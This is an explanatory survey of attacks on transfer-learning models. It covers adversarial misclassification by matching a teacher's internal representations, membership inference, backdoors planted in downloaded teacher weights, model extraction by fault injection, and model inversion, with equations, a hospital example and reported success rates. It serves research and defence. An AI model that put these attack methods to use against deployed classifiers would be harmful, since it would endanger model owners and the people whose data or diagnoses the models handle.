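# Attacks on transfer learning: misclassification, membership inference, backdoors, model extraction, and the place of model inversion

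## How student models are built and what an attacker can reach

Transfer learning builds a machine-learning model for a specific task from a model already trained on a large dataset. The existing model is called the teacher, and the new one is called the student. Research on the security of transfer learning mostly concerns neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. In a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, the last layer computes one score for each class. A student reuses the teacher's layers, so its owner needs far less data and computing time than the teacher's developer did. The reuse also means that an attacker can often download parts of an otherwise private model.

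Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning*, sorted the known attacks on transfer learning into four categories: altering an input so that the student mislabels it (misclassification), finding out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference), planting hidden behaviour (backdoors) and recovering the model's weights (model extraction). They found no study of a fifth, model inversion, which reconstructs data from a model's outputs or weights. How well these attacks work depends on how the owner built the student and which parts of the system the attacker can reach.

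### Copying, freezing and training

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) describes how to build a student from a teacher with N layers. The student's owner copies the first N−1 layers and their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The teacher's last layer scores the teacher's classes, so the owner replaces it with a new classification layer that has one output for each class of the new task. The owner then freezes the first K layers, so their weights don't change during training, and trains the remaining N−K layers on a smaller dataset. Freezing is possible because the early layers of an image model respond to lines, edges and other basic components that many tasks share.

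Three methods differ in the value of K. In the deep-layer feature extractor, K = N−1, so all the copied layers stay frozen and training changes only the new classification layer. A mid-layer feature extractor has a smaller K, so the upper copied layers can adapt to the new task. In full fine-tuning, K = 0, so every layer may change and the teacher's weights are only a starting point. Wang and colleagues recommend the deep-layer method when the task is very similar to the teacher's, and full fine-tuning when the tasks differ a lot and the owner has more data.

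A deep-layer student fits into one line of algebra. Let T(x) be the teacher's internal representation at layer N−1, that is, the list of neuron values that the input x produces there. The student's scores are

S(x) = W·T(x) + b

where W is a matrix of weights with one row for each class, and b is a list of constants, the biases, again one for each class.

Suppose layer N−1 has only two neurons and the student tells daisies from tulips. For one photograph x, T(x) = (2, 1). Training has set the daisy row of W to (1, −0.5), the tulip row to (−0.5, 1), and b to (0, 0.5). The daisy score is 1×2 − 0.5×1 + 0 = 1.5 and the tulip score is −0.5×2 + 1×1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the student's label is "daisy". Classifiers commonly pass such scores through softmax, a function that turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Here the result is (0.73, 0.27), which is the confidence vector.

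The student's owner contributed six numbers to this model, four weights and two biases. The rest is T, and anyone who holds the teacher can compute T(x) for any picture. The formula also gives a second picture with the representation (2, 1) the same confidence vector as the first, whatever the values of W and b.

### Why owners reuse teachers, and what limits the choice of K

Training a good model from scratch takes a lot of data and computation. InceptionV3, a Google image classifier that often serves as a teacher, has 48 layers and was trained on about 1.28 million labelled images for two weeks on eight GPUs. Wang and colleagues used only 10 photographs of each of 65 people to build a face-recognition student from VGG-Face, a public model, and it reached 93.47% accuracy. When they trained the same architecture from random weights, its accuracy was close to that of random guessing, which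 is about 1.5% for 65 people.

They then tried all three methods on four tasks: face, iris, traffic-sign and flower recognition. The face task this time used 90 training images per person. The iris, traffic-sign and flower students came from teachers trained on ImageNet, a general collection of about 1.3 million photographs.

| Student's task | Teacher | Deep-layer (K = N−1) | Mid-layer (best K) | Full fine-tuning (K = 0) |
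|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | VGG-Face | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 layers) | 75.85% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | VGG16 | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs | VGG16 | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
| 102 kinds of flower | ResNet50 | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

On flowers, the deep-layer method classified fewer than half the test images correctly, while full fine-tuning reached 95.59%. On faces, the deep-layer method did better than full fine-tuning. VGG-Face already computes features that distinguish people, and 90 images per person are presumably too few to retrain all sixteen layers without degrading those features.

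K therefore determines both how much of the student an attacker can learn from the teacher and how well the student does its job. An owner who wants a smaller K for security may not have enough training data to use one. When Wang and colleagues cut the face data from 90 to 50 images per person and froze two layers fewer, accuracy fell to 19.1%, while the deep-layer student still reached 97.69%. Training more layers also takes more computation. Wang and colleagues give both as reasons why many software frameworks of the time used the deep-layer method by default.

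Teachers have improved since then. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present a family of image encoders from Meta. An encoder turns an input into a representation, which a separate classifier then labels. The researchers designed these encoders to be used frozen, and report that they outperform specialised models on a broad range of tasks without fine-tuning. *Carve VFM* (2026) independently tested a linear layer on a frozen DINOv3 encoder with 85.7 million parameters and found a mean accuracy of 90.6% over 12 datasets, with 98.2% on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 but 80.0% on textures. Accuracy still depends on the task, though none of these results is as poor as the one for flowers in 2018 (a loose comparison, since the datasets differ). It is therefore likely that fewer owners now have a reason to train the copied layers, and that more students consist of public weights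 up to the last layer.

### Which parts stay public in today's students

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to build an image classifier, which is to put a new classification head on a pretrained encoder and train mainly the head, with the encoder frozen or only slightly adjusted. The private part can be tiny. A chest X-ray classifier in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) combines a frozen DINOv3 encoder of seven billion parameters with a trained head of about 2.1 million, some 0.03% of the total. That head has more than one layer, so the formula above does not describe it exactly, but T is still public and the rest is private. The same is true of students built on a frozen text encoder.

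Owners of language models often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the teacher's published weight matrices unchanged and add to them the product of two much smaller matrices. Only the smaller matrices are trained, so only the adapter is private. With full fine-tuning, only the starting weights are public. Full fine-tuning is no longer limited to rich owners, at least for small models. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists nine language models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, that a user can fully fine-tune on one cloud processor. The collection in *Witness Overlap* (2026) includes 130 models made from public language models by supervised fine-tuning and 30 made by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with base models of up to about eight billion parameters.

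K = 0 means that every layer can change during training, but it doesn't show how much any layer did change. Rezaei and Liu (2019) wrote in their review, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, that the copied layers stay close to the teacher's even after the owner retrains the entire student. Wang and colleagues had more mixed results. Their fully fine-tuned flower student differed greatly from its teacher, but another student, trained for only 25 passes through the data at a very low learning rate, had probably changed little. The teacher's weights may therefore be a good approximation of the second student's weights but useless to someone attacking the first.

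An attacker can often find a student's teacher easily. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, where a tag in a fine-tuned model's metadata can link it to its parent. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that an adapter's metadata may name both the base model and the adapter method. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts about 3.02 million recorded parent–child links in a July 2025 snapshot, covering fine-tuned models, adapters, merged models and quantized (compressed) copies. A teacher can also be the student of another model, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through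 two or more rounds of derivation. These findings cover only public models with accurate metadata, and a company that keeps its student on its own servers does not have to record the teacher.

### What an attacker knows and can reach

A threat model sets out researchers' assumptions about an attacker. For Rezaei and Liu, it consists of the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities or knowledge, and the target. A white-box attacker knows a model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines white-box knowledge more broadly to include the training data, and uses "gray-box" for everything between the two extremes.

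A query is an input that the attacker submits to see the model's answer. Some services return only a label, while others return the whole confidence vector. The vector reveals more, because an attacker who sees only the label can't tell "daisy" at 0.51 confidence from "daisy" at 0.99.

With transfer learning, an attacker can have both white-box access to the teacher and black-box access to the student. Papers that describe the student as a black box can still differ in what they let the attacker know and do. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with both kinds of access who also knows which layers the owner froze, has none of the student's training data, and may get only one query. Ye and colleagues' attacker cannot query the student but observes its confidence scores and holds a few samples, fewer than ten per class, from the same distribution as the student's training data. *With Great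 Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows at least the public backbone (the reused part of the teacher) and perhaps some of the training recipe.

Before a teacher model is released, an attacker may be able to change it by tampering with its training data or weights, or by uploading a doctored copy as if it were the original. Student models later built from that teacher may inherit whatever the attacker planted.

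Once the teacher is public, read access to it is enough for many purposes. An attacker can compute T(x) on a private machine for as many inputs as needed, and the student's owner cannot detect this. Keeping the teacher proprietary might not prevent it, because an attacker could obtain the teacher by posing as someone who wants to build a student, as Wang and colleagues point out.

Any customer of an online service that runs the student can see its outputs, and sometimes others can too, when they see results meant for someone else. An attacker can obtain the student's weights, including W and b, when the owner publishes the student or installs it on devices that other people hold.

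Finally, an attacker may target the hardware on which the student runs. In fault injection, the attacker deliberately disturbs a computation and watches how the output changes. Side channels are indirect traces of a computation, such as running time or power consumption, from which an attacker can infer secret values. A rowhammer attack exploits disturbance errors in a computer's memory and requires only an unprivileged program on the same machine as the model. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, including query access and control of the training data, the model's parameters and the source code. Hardware access, which is plainly harder to get than a download, is not among the six.

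### What each kind of evidence can establish

A literature review can establish what researchers had published by a certain date and how the pieces relate, but it is less reliable for showing that no work exists on a topic. Rezaei and Liu wrote in 2019 that no study had yet looked at exploratory attacks on transfer learning, their term for a group that includes membership inference, model extraction and model inversion. Three years later, Ye and colleagues cited work on both membership inference and model extraction. Reviewers also can't read everything. Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that their survey is exhaustive, and they put the literature since 2021 at more than 11,354 references by July 2024.

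Laboratory experiments can isolate causes because the experimenter controls both the teacher and the student and can change one thing at a time. Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 models from 21 families of backbones, using four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets, and made about 20,000 comparisons that varied how much the simulated attacker knew about the target. This design can show which knowledge helps an attacker and by how much. The success rates apply to the conditions of the experiment, which often favor the attacker. Wang and colleagues call their main results upper bounds because they assume the attacker knows exactly how the owner built the student.

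Two inputs with identical T(x) receive identical scores. This can be proved for all W and b, so it needs no experiment. But an attacker who may alter a picture only slightly will rarely get an identical T(x), and how close it must be has to be measured. Defenders have few proofs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs on which modern cryptography often relies, and defences are mostly empirical. People adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

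Tests on deployed systems show whether laboratory studies are right to assume that services offer few teacher models, that default settings freeze layers, and that queries return confidence scores. Ethics and law limit such tests. Wang and colleagues followed tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and PyTorch, and attacked only the student models they had built, not those of real customers. Their results therefore apply to anyone who followed the same instructions in 2018, but how many customers did so is unknown.

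## What literature reviews show: four categories and a missing fifth

The four categories come from a paper by Ye and colleagues that mainly presents two new attacks. In its related-work section, from March 2022, they sort seven studies of transfer learning into these categories and discuss studies of model inversion separately. No study appears in both groups because, they say, inversion attacks have targeted only "standalone" models. They don't define "standalone", but their inversion studies include attacks on federated learning, in which many devices train one model together, so the word probably means only that the model wasn't built from a teacher.

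### Seven studies in four categories

Ye and colleagues define a misclassification attack as one that makes a student assign targeted inputs to classes the attacker chooses. They place three studies in this category. Wang and colleagues (2018) altered an image so that its internal representation at layer K matched that of an image from another class. Rezaei and Liu, in an attack paper separate from their review, crafted inputs that strongly activate a single neuron at layer N−1, a method that requires no sample of the target class. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, changed some of the teacher's weights instead of the input.

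In membership inference, the attacker targets the training set of either the student or the teacher and uses the other model to help. An attacker who has a student model may therefore learn about people whose data only the teacher's developer had. The only study in this category is by Hidano and colleagues (2021), who used a student's weights to build shadow models, which are imitations of a target that an attacker can use to develop an attack.

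In a backdoor attack, the attacker prepares a trigger, usually a small pattern for images, and the victim model assigns any input that carries it to a class of the attacker's choice. Yao and colleagues (2019) tied the trigger to an intermediate layer of the teacher, so that students inherit the backdoor when they copy that layer. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), a different group from Wang and colleagues (2018), retrained the teacher on inputs that contained the trigger.

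Finally, model extraction means discovering the parameters of a target model, "typically the structure and weights". This category also has one study, in which Breier and colleagues (2021) injected faults into a running student model and worked out the weights of its last hidden layer from the changes in its output.

Model inversion would be the fifth category. The table compares all five in their usual form.

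| Attack | Attacker's goal | What the attacker holds | What the attacker changes | When it happens | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | A wrong label for a chosen input | The teacher's weights and an input to alter | The input | While the student is in use | People who rely on the label |
| Membership inference | To learn whether a record was in the training data | The record, and outputs or weights of the student or teacher | Nothing | After training | The person the record describes |
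| Backdoor | Wrong labels whenever the trigger appears | Control of the teacher, or of a copy that owners will download | The teacher, and later the input | Before the owner trains the student, then again in use | Owners and users of every student built from that teacher |
| Model extraction | The student's weights, or a working copy | Query access, or access to the hardware | Nothing, or the computation if the attacker injects faults | While the student is in use | The student's owner |
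| Model inversion | The content of an input or of training data | The student's confidence scores, the teacher's weights and a few similar samples | Nothing | While the student is in use | The person the data describes |

### One hospital, five attacks

Ye and colleagues illustrate inversion with a small hospital that has too few X-ray images to train an accurate classifier, so it builds a student model from a large hospital's model or a public image classifier. The hospital is also exposed to the other four attacks. Suppose its teacher model is public and the student labels chest X-rays "tuberculosis" or "clear".

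An infectious applicant for a job that requires a clear chest X-ray could attempt a misclassification attack. The applicant uses the public teacher model to calculate small pixel changes that bring the X-ray's internal representation close to that of a healthy chest, then submits the altered file. If the attack works, the hospital sends the applicant away untreated.

Membership inference requires a copy of the record being tested, such as a patient's X-ray. An insurer that has the X-ray could try to find out whether a hospital trained its classifier on it. If the training set contained only patients tested for tuberculosis, the insurer would learn from a positive result that this patient had been tested. Vassilev and colleagues make the same point about a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis.

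A backdoor attack would begin before the hospital had a classifier. The attacker uploads a doctored copy of the teacher, and the hospital downloads it and trains its student. The student does well on the hospital's test images because none of them carries the trigger, a certain small mark in one corner. Later, the student classifies any X-ray with that mark as "clear". Other hospitals that started from the same copy have the same problem, even if they made no mistakes in training.

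A company that wants to sell a similar classifier without collecting X-rays might try model extraction. It already has the teacher, so if the hospital froze every copied layer, the company only needs to recover W and b. These contain 2,002 numbers if the internal representation has 1,000 values and there are two classes. Rezaei and Liu suggested in 2019 that extraction may therefore be easier against a student than against a model whose layers are all secret. Extraction deprives the hospital of the value of its work. It doesn't directly harm patients, but someone who has the weights can use white-box access to prepare other attacks.

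In model inversion, the attacker sees the confidence scores for one patient and tries to reconstruct that patient's X-ray. The patient need not be in the training set, so inversion puts different people at risk than membership inference does. Although the scores already contain the diagnosis, a chest X-ray can also show things the classifier never reports, such as an implant or an old fracture. Ye and colleagues give a different reason for reconstructing the image, which is that the output may be a bare list of numbers, meaningless to the attacker until the image shows the patient's condition. This is not very convincing, since their attacker also holds a few samples of each class and so probably knows what the classes are.

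The hospital is also a hard case for the attack, because its two confidence scores add up to 1 and so give an attacker only one independent number from which to rebuild a picture. Ye and colleagues tested their methods on faces and handwritten digits, with more classes, so the X-ray example shows why inversion would matter but is not evidence that it would succeed there.

### Goals, means and a disputed case

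Three of the four category names describe the attacker's goal, but "backdoor" describes a method, which in a classifier results in misclassification. An attack that plants something in the teacher model so that student models mislabel an input could therefore fit either category, and reviewers have disagreed about how to classify one such attack.

Ji and colleagues start from a genuine feature extractor, the part of a teacher that turns an input into an internal representation. They choose one input, for example a photograph of the attacker's face, and a reference photograph of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. They add noise and blur to both so that the attack tolerates small differences in the picture the system receives. Then they adjust a small subset of the extractor's weights until the two faces have similar values in the features that matter most for classifying them. They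 keep the same architecture because a developer could easily notice a change to it. Once the weights are changed, the attacker has no control over inputs, and the attack works without it.

Ye and colleagues categorize this attack as misclassification, alongside attacks that don't modify the teacher model. Three years earlier, Rezaei and Liu had described it as data poisoning that creates a backdoor. Ji and colleagues call the chosen input a "trigger" and compare their work with earlier backdoor attacks, which they consider less realistic because those attacks assume some influence over the inputs.

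Ji and colleagues' attack belongs with the backdoors because the same defence works against it. For the hospital, the altered weights matter more than the kind of trigger. If it made sure that its copy of the teacher was identical to a trustworthy original, it would stop Ji and colleagues' attack and the two backdoor attacks, but not the applicant who changes pixels. Ye and colleagues' choice still has some merit, since they define a backdoor trigger as one that makes the model misclassify *any* input that carries it. In Ji and colleagues' attack, the trigger is one particular photograph together with its noisy variants, and nobody can paste it onto another picture.

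Vassilev and colleagues avoid the difficulty by naming the method and the result separately. They use "model poisoning" for any attack that modifies a model's parameters. The result can be targeted, affecting a few chosen samples, or a backdoor. Under this scheme, Ji and colleagues' attack is model poisoning with a targeted result.

The definition of extraction has a different weakness in that it covers too little. An attacker who wants to use or sell the hospital's classifier doesn't need its exact weights, only a model that gives the same answers. The confidence vectors can't determine the exact weights anyway. In the classifier for daisies and tulips, the rows of W are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the representation is T(x) = (2, 1). Adding 5 to all four weights raises both scores by 5×2 + 5×1 = 15, from 1.5 and 0.5 to 16.5 and 15.5. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores,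 so the confidence vector is still (0.73, 0.27). The same holds for every other picture, so the two models behave identically despite their different weights.

Other reviewers include such functional copies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, define extraction as creating a surrogate that performs similarly to the target, usually by an attacker who can only send queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible and that even reconstructing a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general. The claim seems too strong, since their own list of techniques includes computing a network's weights algebraically. It also concerns attackers who query a whole secret model, whereas Breier and colleagues disturbed the computation to recover a single layer of a student whose other layers came from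 a known teacher.

Ye and colleagues list only that one study under extraction, so readers can learn little from the category about attackers on the internet, who can send queries but can't inject faults into somebody else's hardware.

### Where other reviewers put inversion

Yang and colleagues cover pretrained models in general and group attacks by what the attacker changes: nothing ("No-Change"), the input ("Input-Change") or the model ("Model-Change"). Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, survey foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many applications depend on. They classify attacks by their direction between data and models. Poisoning a dataset to corrupt a model is a data→model attack, and recovering private data from a model is a model→data attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks first by the attacker's objective (violating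 a system's availability, integrity or privacy), then by the attacker's capabilities and knowledge and the stage of learning.

| Attack | Rezaei and Liu | Yang and colleagues | Wang and Luan | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification by altered input | Evasion | Input-Change | Left to earlier surveys | Integrity (evasion) |
| Membership inference | Exploratory | No-Change or Input-Change | Model→data | Privacy |
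| Backdoor | Data poisoning | Model-Change, or Input-Change if it sits in a prompt | Data→model | Integrity (poisoning) |
| Model extraction | Exploratory | No-Change | Model→model | Privacy |
| Model inversion | Exploratory | Not listed | Model→data | Privacy (data reconstruction) |

Inversion has an obvious place in three of these schemes. In each it stands beside membership inference, as another way of getting private information out of a model. Vassilev and colleagues put extraction in the same group, on the grounds that a model's weights are confidential too, although they note that traditional cybersecurity would call this confidentiality rather than privacy. (The index of attacks at the front of their taxonomy is a less safe guide than the chapters. The web page for Vassilev and colleagues' publication has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.)

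The exception is Yang and colleagues' survey, which describes nine types of attack, none of them inversion. This is surprising because Tianqing Zhu and Wanlei Zhou, who co-wrote the survey, had also co-written the paper by Ye and colleagues. The attack in that paper fits poorly in the survey's "No-Change" category, even though an inversion attacker changes neither the input nor the model. The survey assumes that a No-Change attacker knows nothing about the model's structure or weights, whereas Ye and colleagues' attacker knows everything about the teacher and cannot query the student. The survey's scheme treats the target as one model, either open or closed, so it has no good place for a student whose lower layers are public.

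Wang and Luan's directions raise a similar problem. They reserve model→model for extraction, but in transfer learning a backdoor also passes from one model to another when the owner copies the teacher's layers. In Ji and colleagues' version, the attacker edits the weights directly without poisoning any dataset. Data→model doesn't describe these backdoors very well.

Part of the disagreement is over what inversion recovers. For Ye and colleagues, the attacker reconstructs the particular input, such as today's patient's X-ray, that produced an output. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for attacks that reconstruct representative examples of a class in the training data. They write that the resulting images resemble the training images in meaning, but that the attack cannot directly reconstruct the training data. A hospital worried about inversion in the first sense should hide its confidence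 scores from outsiders, while inversion in the second sense puts at risk the patients whose images are in its training archive.

Three reviews classify one well-known experiment differently. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers from the training text of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by prompting it. Ye and colleagues mention this work among black-box inversion attacks. Yang and colleagues file it under membership inference, even though the attackers learned the content of records and not just their presence in the training data. Wang and Luan give training-data extraction its own heading and cite the same work as showing that extraction can be reduced to membership inference. A count of inversion studies would therefore differ from review to review.

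Ye and colleagues' four categories omit other attacks besides inversion. They don't cover attacks on availability, such as the energy-latency attacks described by Vassilev and colleagues, in which an attacker with only query access disrupts other people's timely use of a model. Vassilev and colleagues also list property inference, which reveals facts about a training set as a whole. In the hospital's case, it might reveal the share of patients who have tuberculosis. Which attacks seem to be missing depends on the list used for comparison, and Ye and colleagues did not claim that theirs was complete in this sense. They called inversion a common type of attack that nobody had investigated for transfer learning.

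### What a gap in the literature means

A review can establish that an attack is possible by citing one sound experiment, at least under that experiment's conditions. When a review reports that nobody has studied an attack, the reviewers may have missed the work, or the attack may have been studied under another name. Researchers may also have tried the attack, failed, and published nothing.

The reviews of transfer learning give some reason for caution. In 2019, Rezaei and Liu counted three studies with strong attacks on it. They did not include Yao and colleagues' backdoor attack, published the same year. The same three studies make up Ye and colleagues' entire misclassification category in 2022. Someone probably published another such attack in between, so the category looks more like a set of examples than a complete list. Ye and colleagues report no databases or search terms. They cite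 a membership-inference study of transfer learning by Zou and colleagues (2020) in their introduction but leave it out of their classification. They qualify their claim to be the first to study inversion in this setting with the usual "to the best of our knowledge", and they had an interest in the gap because their paper was meant to fill it.

A review may say little about a topic because others have already covered it well. Wang and Luan say little about classical adversarial inputs, the misclassification attacks in the table above, because many earlier surveys cover them. They also list a survey devoted to model inversion, by Fang and colleagues (2024). Model inversion was well studied by then, and the gap that Ye and colleagues described was only in research on inversion in transfer learning.

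Even a real gap in the literature is evidence only of what researchers have worked on, not of whether systems are safe. Rezaei and Liu interpreted the gap they found in 2019 this way, and warned that the unstudied attacks might be easier against student models because the attacker already knows the feature extractor.

Ye and colleagues give a technical reason why a student might have seemed safe from inversion. The white-box methods they knew of need the target's gradients, which show how its error changes as each weight changes, and an attacker cannot compute these without knowing how the owner measured error in training. The black-box methods need many queries. This is a better argument for safety than an absence of papers, but it holds only against those methods and only while the owner allows no queries. A hospital that offered its classifier as an online service would lose the protection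 against black-box methods. For comparison, Ye and colleagues ran a standard inversion method from 2019 against their students, this time with direct queries and half of the test data. Its reconstructions had lower errors than those of both new attacks, on faces and on digits. So a method that could invert a student had existed for about three years, and as far as Ye and colleagues knew, nobody had reported trying it on one.

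## Experiments that alter the input: misclassification

An adversarial example is a picture altered to make a classifier mislabel it. Normally, an attacker with white-box access calculates which pixel changes will alter the label, while one with black-box access tries out changes and watches the output, which often takes hundreds to millions of queries. Neither method works against a student whose weights are private and whose owner limits queries. With transfer learning, however, the attacker can do all the calculation on the public teacher and submit only the finished picture to the student.

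### Matching another picture's representation

Wang and colleagues start from a source picture x_s, which the attacker wants the student to mislabel, and a target picture x_t from the class the attacker wants as the label. They look for an altered picture x′ that solves

minimise ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖ subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

T_K(x) is the teacher's internal representation of x at layer K, and the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The function d measures how much the picture has changed, and P is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows. For d they use DSSIM, a measure of image distortion that compares brightness, contrast and patterns of neighbouring pixels, and runs from 0 for identical pictures to 1. When they limited the plain pixel-by-pixel distance instead, the altered faces often had marks like tattoos. Solving the problem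 meant adjusting the pixels 2,000 times, which took about two minutes per picture on one graphics card.

Two inputs with identical representations at layer N−1 receive identical scores, and the same holds at any earlier layer K if the student's first K layers are frozen copies of the teacher's. Each layer computes only from the output of the layer before it, so after an exact match the student gives x′ the same label as x_t, whatever weights the owner has trained above K. Some networks, including ResNet50, have shortcuts that skip layers, but the argument still holds if the attacker matches the output of a whole block of layers, because the next block takes only that output as its input.

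An exact match is rarely possible within a small budget. For a student with only one trained layer, a little algebra shows how close is close enough. Let r be the remaining difference, T(x′) − T(x_t), and let m be the gap between the target class's score and a rival's score on the target picture. If w_t and w_j are the two classes' rows of W, the remaining difference changes that gap by (w_t − w_j)·r, which can't be larger than ‖w_t − w_j‖ × ‖r‖. The student must therefore output the target class whenever

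‖r‖ < m / ‖w_t − w_j‖ for every rival class j

For the student that tells daisies from tulips, the daisy picture has the representation T(x) = (2, 1). Suppose a tulip picture has the representation (1, 2). It scores 0 for daisy and 2 for tulip, so m = 2. The rows of W differ by (−1.5, 1.5), which has length 2.12, so the student labels any representation within 2/2.12 = 0.94 of (1, 2) "tulip". The daisy picture starts 1.41 away, so the attacker needs to close only a little over a third of the distance. The attacker can't know this because W is secret, and so tries to get as close as the budget allows.

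When the owner has trained several layers above K, the remaining difference passes through all of them and may grow or shrink, so this bound no longer applies. If the owner has also trained layers below the one the attacker matched, the whole argument fails, because the student's representation at that layer is no longer the T_K(x) that the attacker matched.

### Success and the number of frozen layers

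Wang and colleagues made 1,000 targeted and 1,000 non-targeted attempts on each of four students, with randomly chosen source and target pictures. A targeted attempt succeeded only if the student gave the target picture's label, while a non-targeted attempt succeeded if the student gave any wrong label. For non-targeted attacks, they used five target pictures for each source and kept the attempt that came closest to its target.

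| Student's task | Frozen layers | Budget P | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 faces | All 15 copied layers | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | All 15 copied layers | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | 10 | 0.01 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | None | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The targeted rate for flowers is about the same as random guessing among the student's 102 classes. For the infectious applicant with the altered X-ray, the two kinds of attack are the same, because the student has only two labels, "tuberculosis" and "clear", and only one of them is wrong.

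Success falls as the owner trains more layers, but the four students also differ in task, budget and number of classes, so we can't conclude from the table alone that freezing is the cause. Attacks on different layers of the same student give better evidence. On faces, the attack succeeded more than 88.4% of the time when it matched layer 13 or deeper, but only 1.2% of the time at layer 10 or shallower. Shallow layers respond to lines and edges, which an attacker can hardly imitate without visibly changing the picture. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and was lower on both sides of it. An attacker who doesn't know K can therefore start at the deepest layer and work backwards, using a few queries to see where success is highest.

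Non-targeted attacks on the iris student succeeded nearly every time, whichever layer they matched. Wang and colleagues found that this student was unusually sensitive to noise, and almost any disturbance changed its label. Its 100% non-targeted success rate is therefore poor evidence for representation matching, although its 95.9% targeted rate is good evidence.

As a control, they also used a leading white-box method to make adversarial examples against the teacher's own classifier, and fewer than 0.3% of these fooled the students. That method looks for changes that cross the boundaries between the teacher's classes, and the student's owner has discarded the layer that draws those boundaries. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, ran a similar check with three white-box methods and saw most success rates fall from almost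 100% on the teacher to about 2% on the students. An attack on the student therefore has to target what the student inherits from the teacher.

### Attacks without a target picture

Representation matching requires a picture from the target class. An attacker who wants to get past a face-recognition lock often has no such picture, and one who did might simply show it to the camera. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, removed this requirement by exploiting the way the final layer adds up its inputs. Their attacker picks one neuron, i, at layer N−1 and searches for a picture that gives it a huge value while every other neuron in the layer stays at zero or below. The search minimises

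γ(T(x)_i − 1000)² + β Σ max(0, T(x)_l)²

where the sum runs over all the other neurons l, and γ and β set how much each part matters. They used γ = 1 and β = 0.01, because the large neuron matters far more than any one of the 4,095 others.

In the flower example, a picture with the representation (1000, 0) scores 1,000 for daisy and −499.5 for tulip, so softmax gives "daisy" a confidence of practically 1. The representation (0, 1000) does the same for "tulip". Neither picture needs to look like a flower. The method works on any student in which some class gives the chosen neuron a clearly larger weight than the other classes do. The attacker learns which class by submitting the picture. The attacker can build a set of such pictures once and try it on every student of the same teacher.

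Rezaei and Liu tested this on students of VGG-Face with all the copied layers frozen. A student trained to recognize five people classified 87.82% of the crafted pictures as one of them with more than 99% confidence. With twenty people, the figure was 79.16%. Photographs of strangers produced such confident matches 12.60% of the time. ZOO, a black-box method that never uses the teacher, reached 76.12% but took more than a million queries to the student, while Rezaei and Liu's attack took one, so limiting queries offers little protection. However, the attacker can't choose whom to impersonate on the first try. It took an average of 48 pictures to get a match for each of the five people at least once, and 413 for all twenty.

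Rezaei and Liu put no limit on how far the attack may change the pixels, so the resulting pictures may look nothing like a face, and a guard watching the camera would probably notice. Software can also detect the attack by checking for extreme neuron values. The largest value they observed in ordinary face pictures was 47.22. When they crafted pictures with a maximum neuron value of 50 instead of 1,000, effectiveness fell to 0.0007%, and at 200 it was 0.27%. An owner who rejects inputs with extreme values would stop this version of the attack with little downside, though a threshold set too low would turn away some genuine faces.

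*Headless Horseman* (2020), by Abdelkader and colleagues, describes an attack that makes only small changes to the picture and needs no knowledge of the student's classes. The attacker runs the picture through the complete teacher, including its original classification layer, notes which of the teacher's classes score highly, and alters the pixels to push the picture towards one of them. The attacker hopes that a change large enough to alter the teacher's label will also shift the internal representation enough to alter the student's. On a student with frozen layers that sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, about half as large an increase.

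This result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' control, in which examples made against the teacher's classifier almost never fooled a student. Part of the reason may be that the control's white-box method is designed to keep its changes as small as possible, whereas Abdelkader and colleagues kept altering the input for up to 80 steps within a fixed limit. But one of the methods that Wu and colleagues tried also makes the largest change its limit allows, in a single step, and it did badly against students too. The CIFAR-10 student's unusual fragility probably explains more of the difference, since noise alone doubled its error rate.

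### Text students

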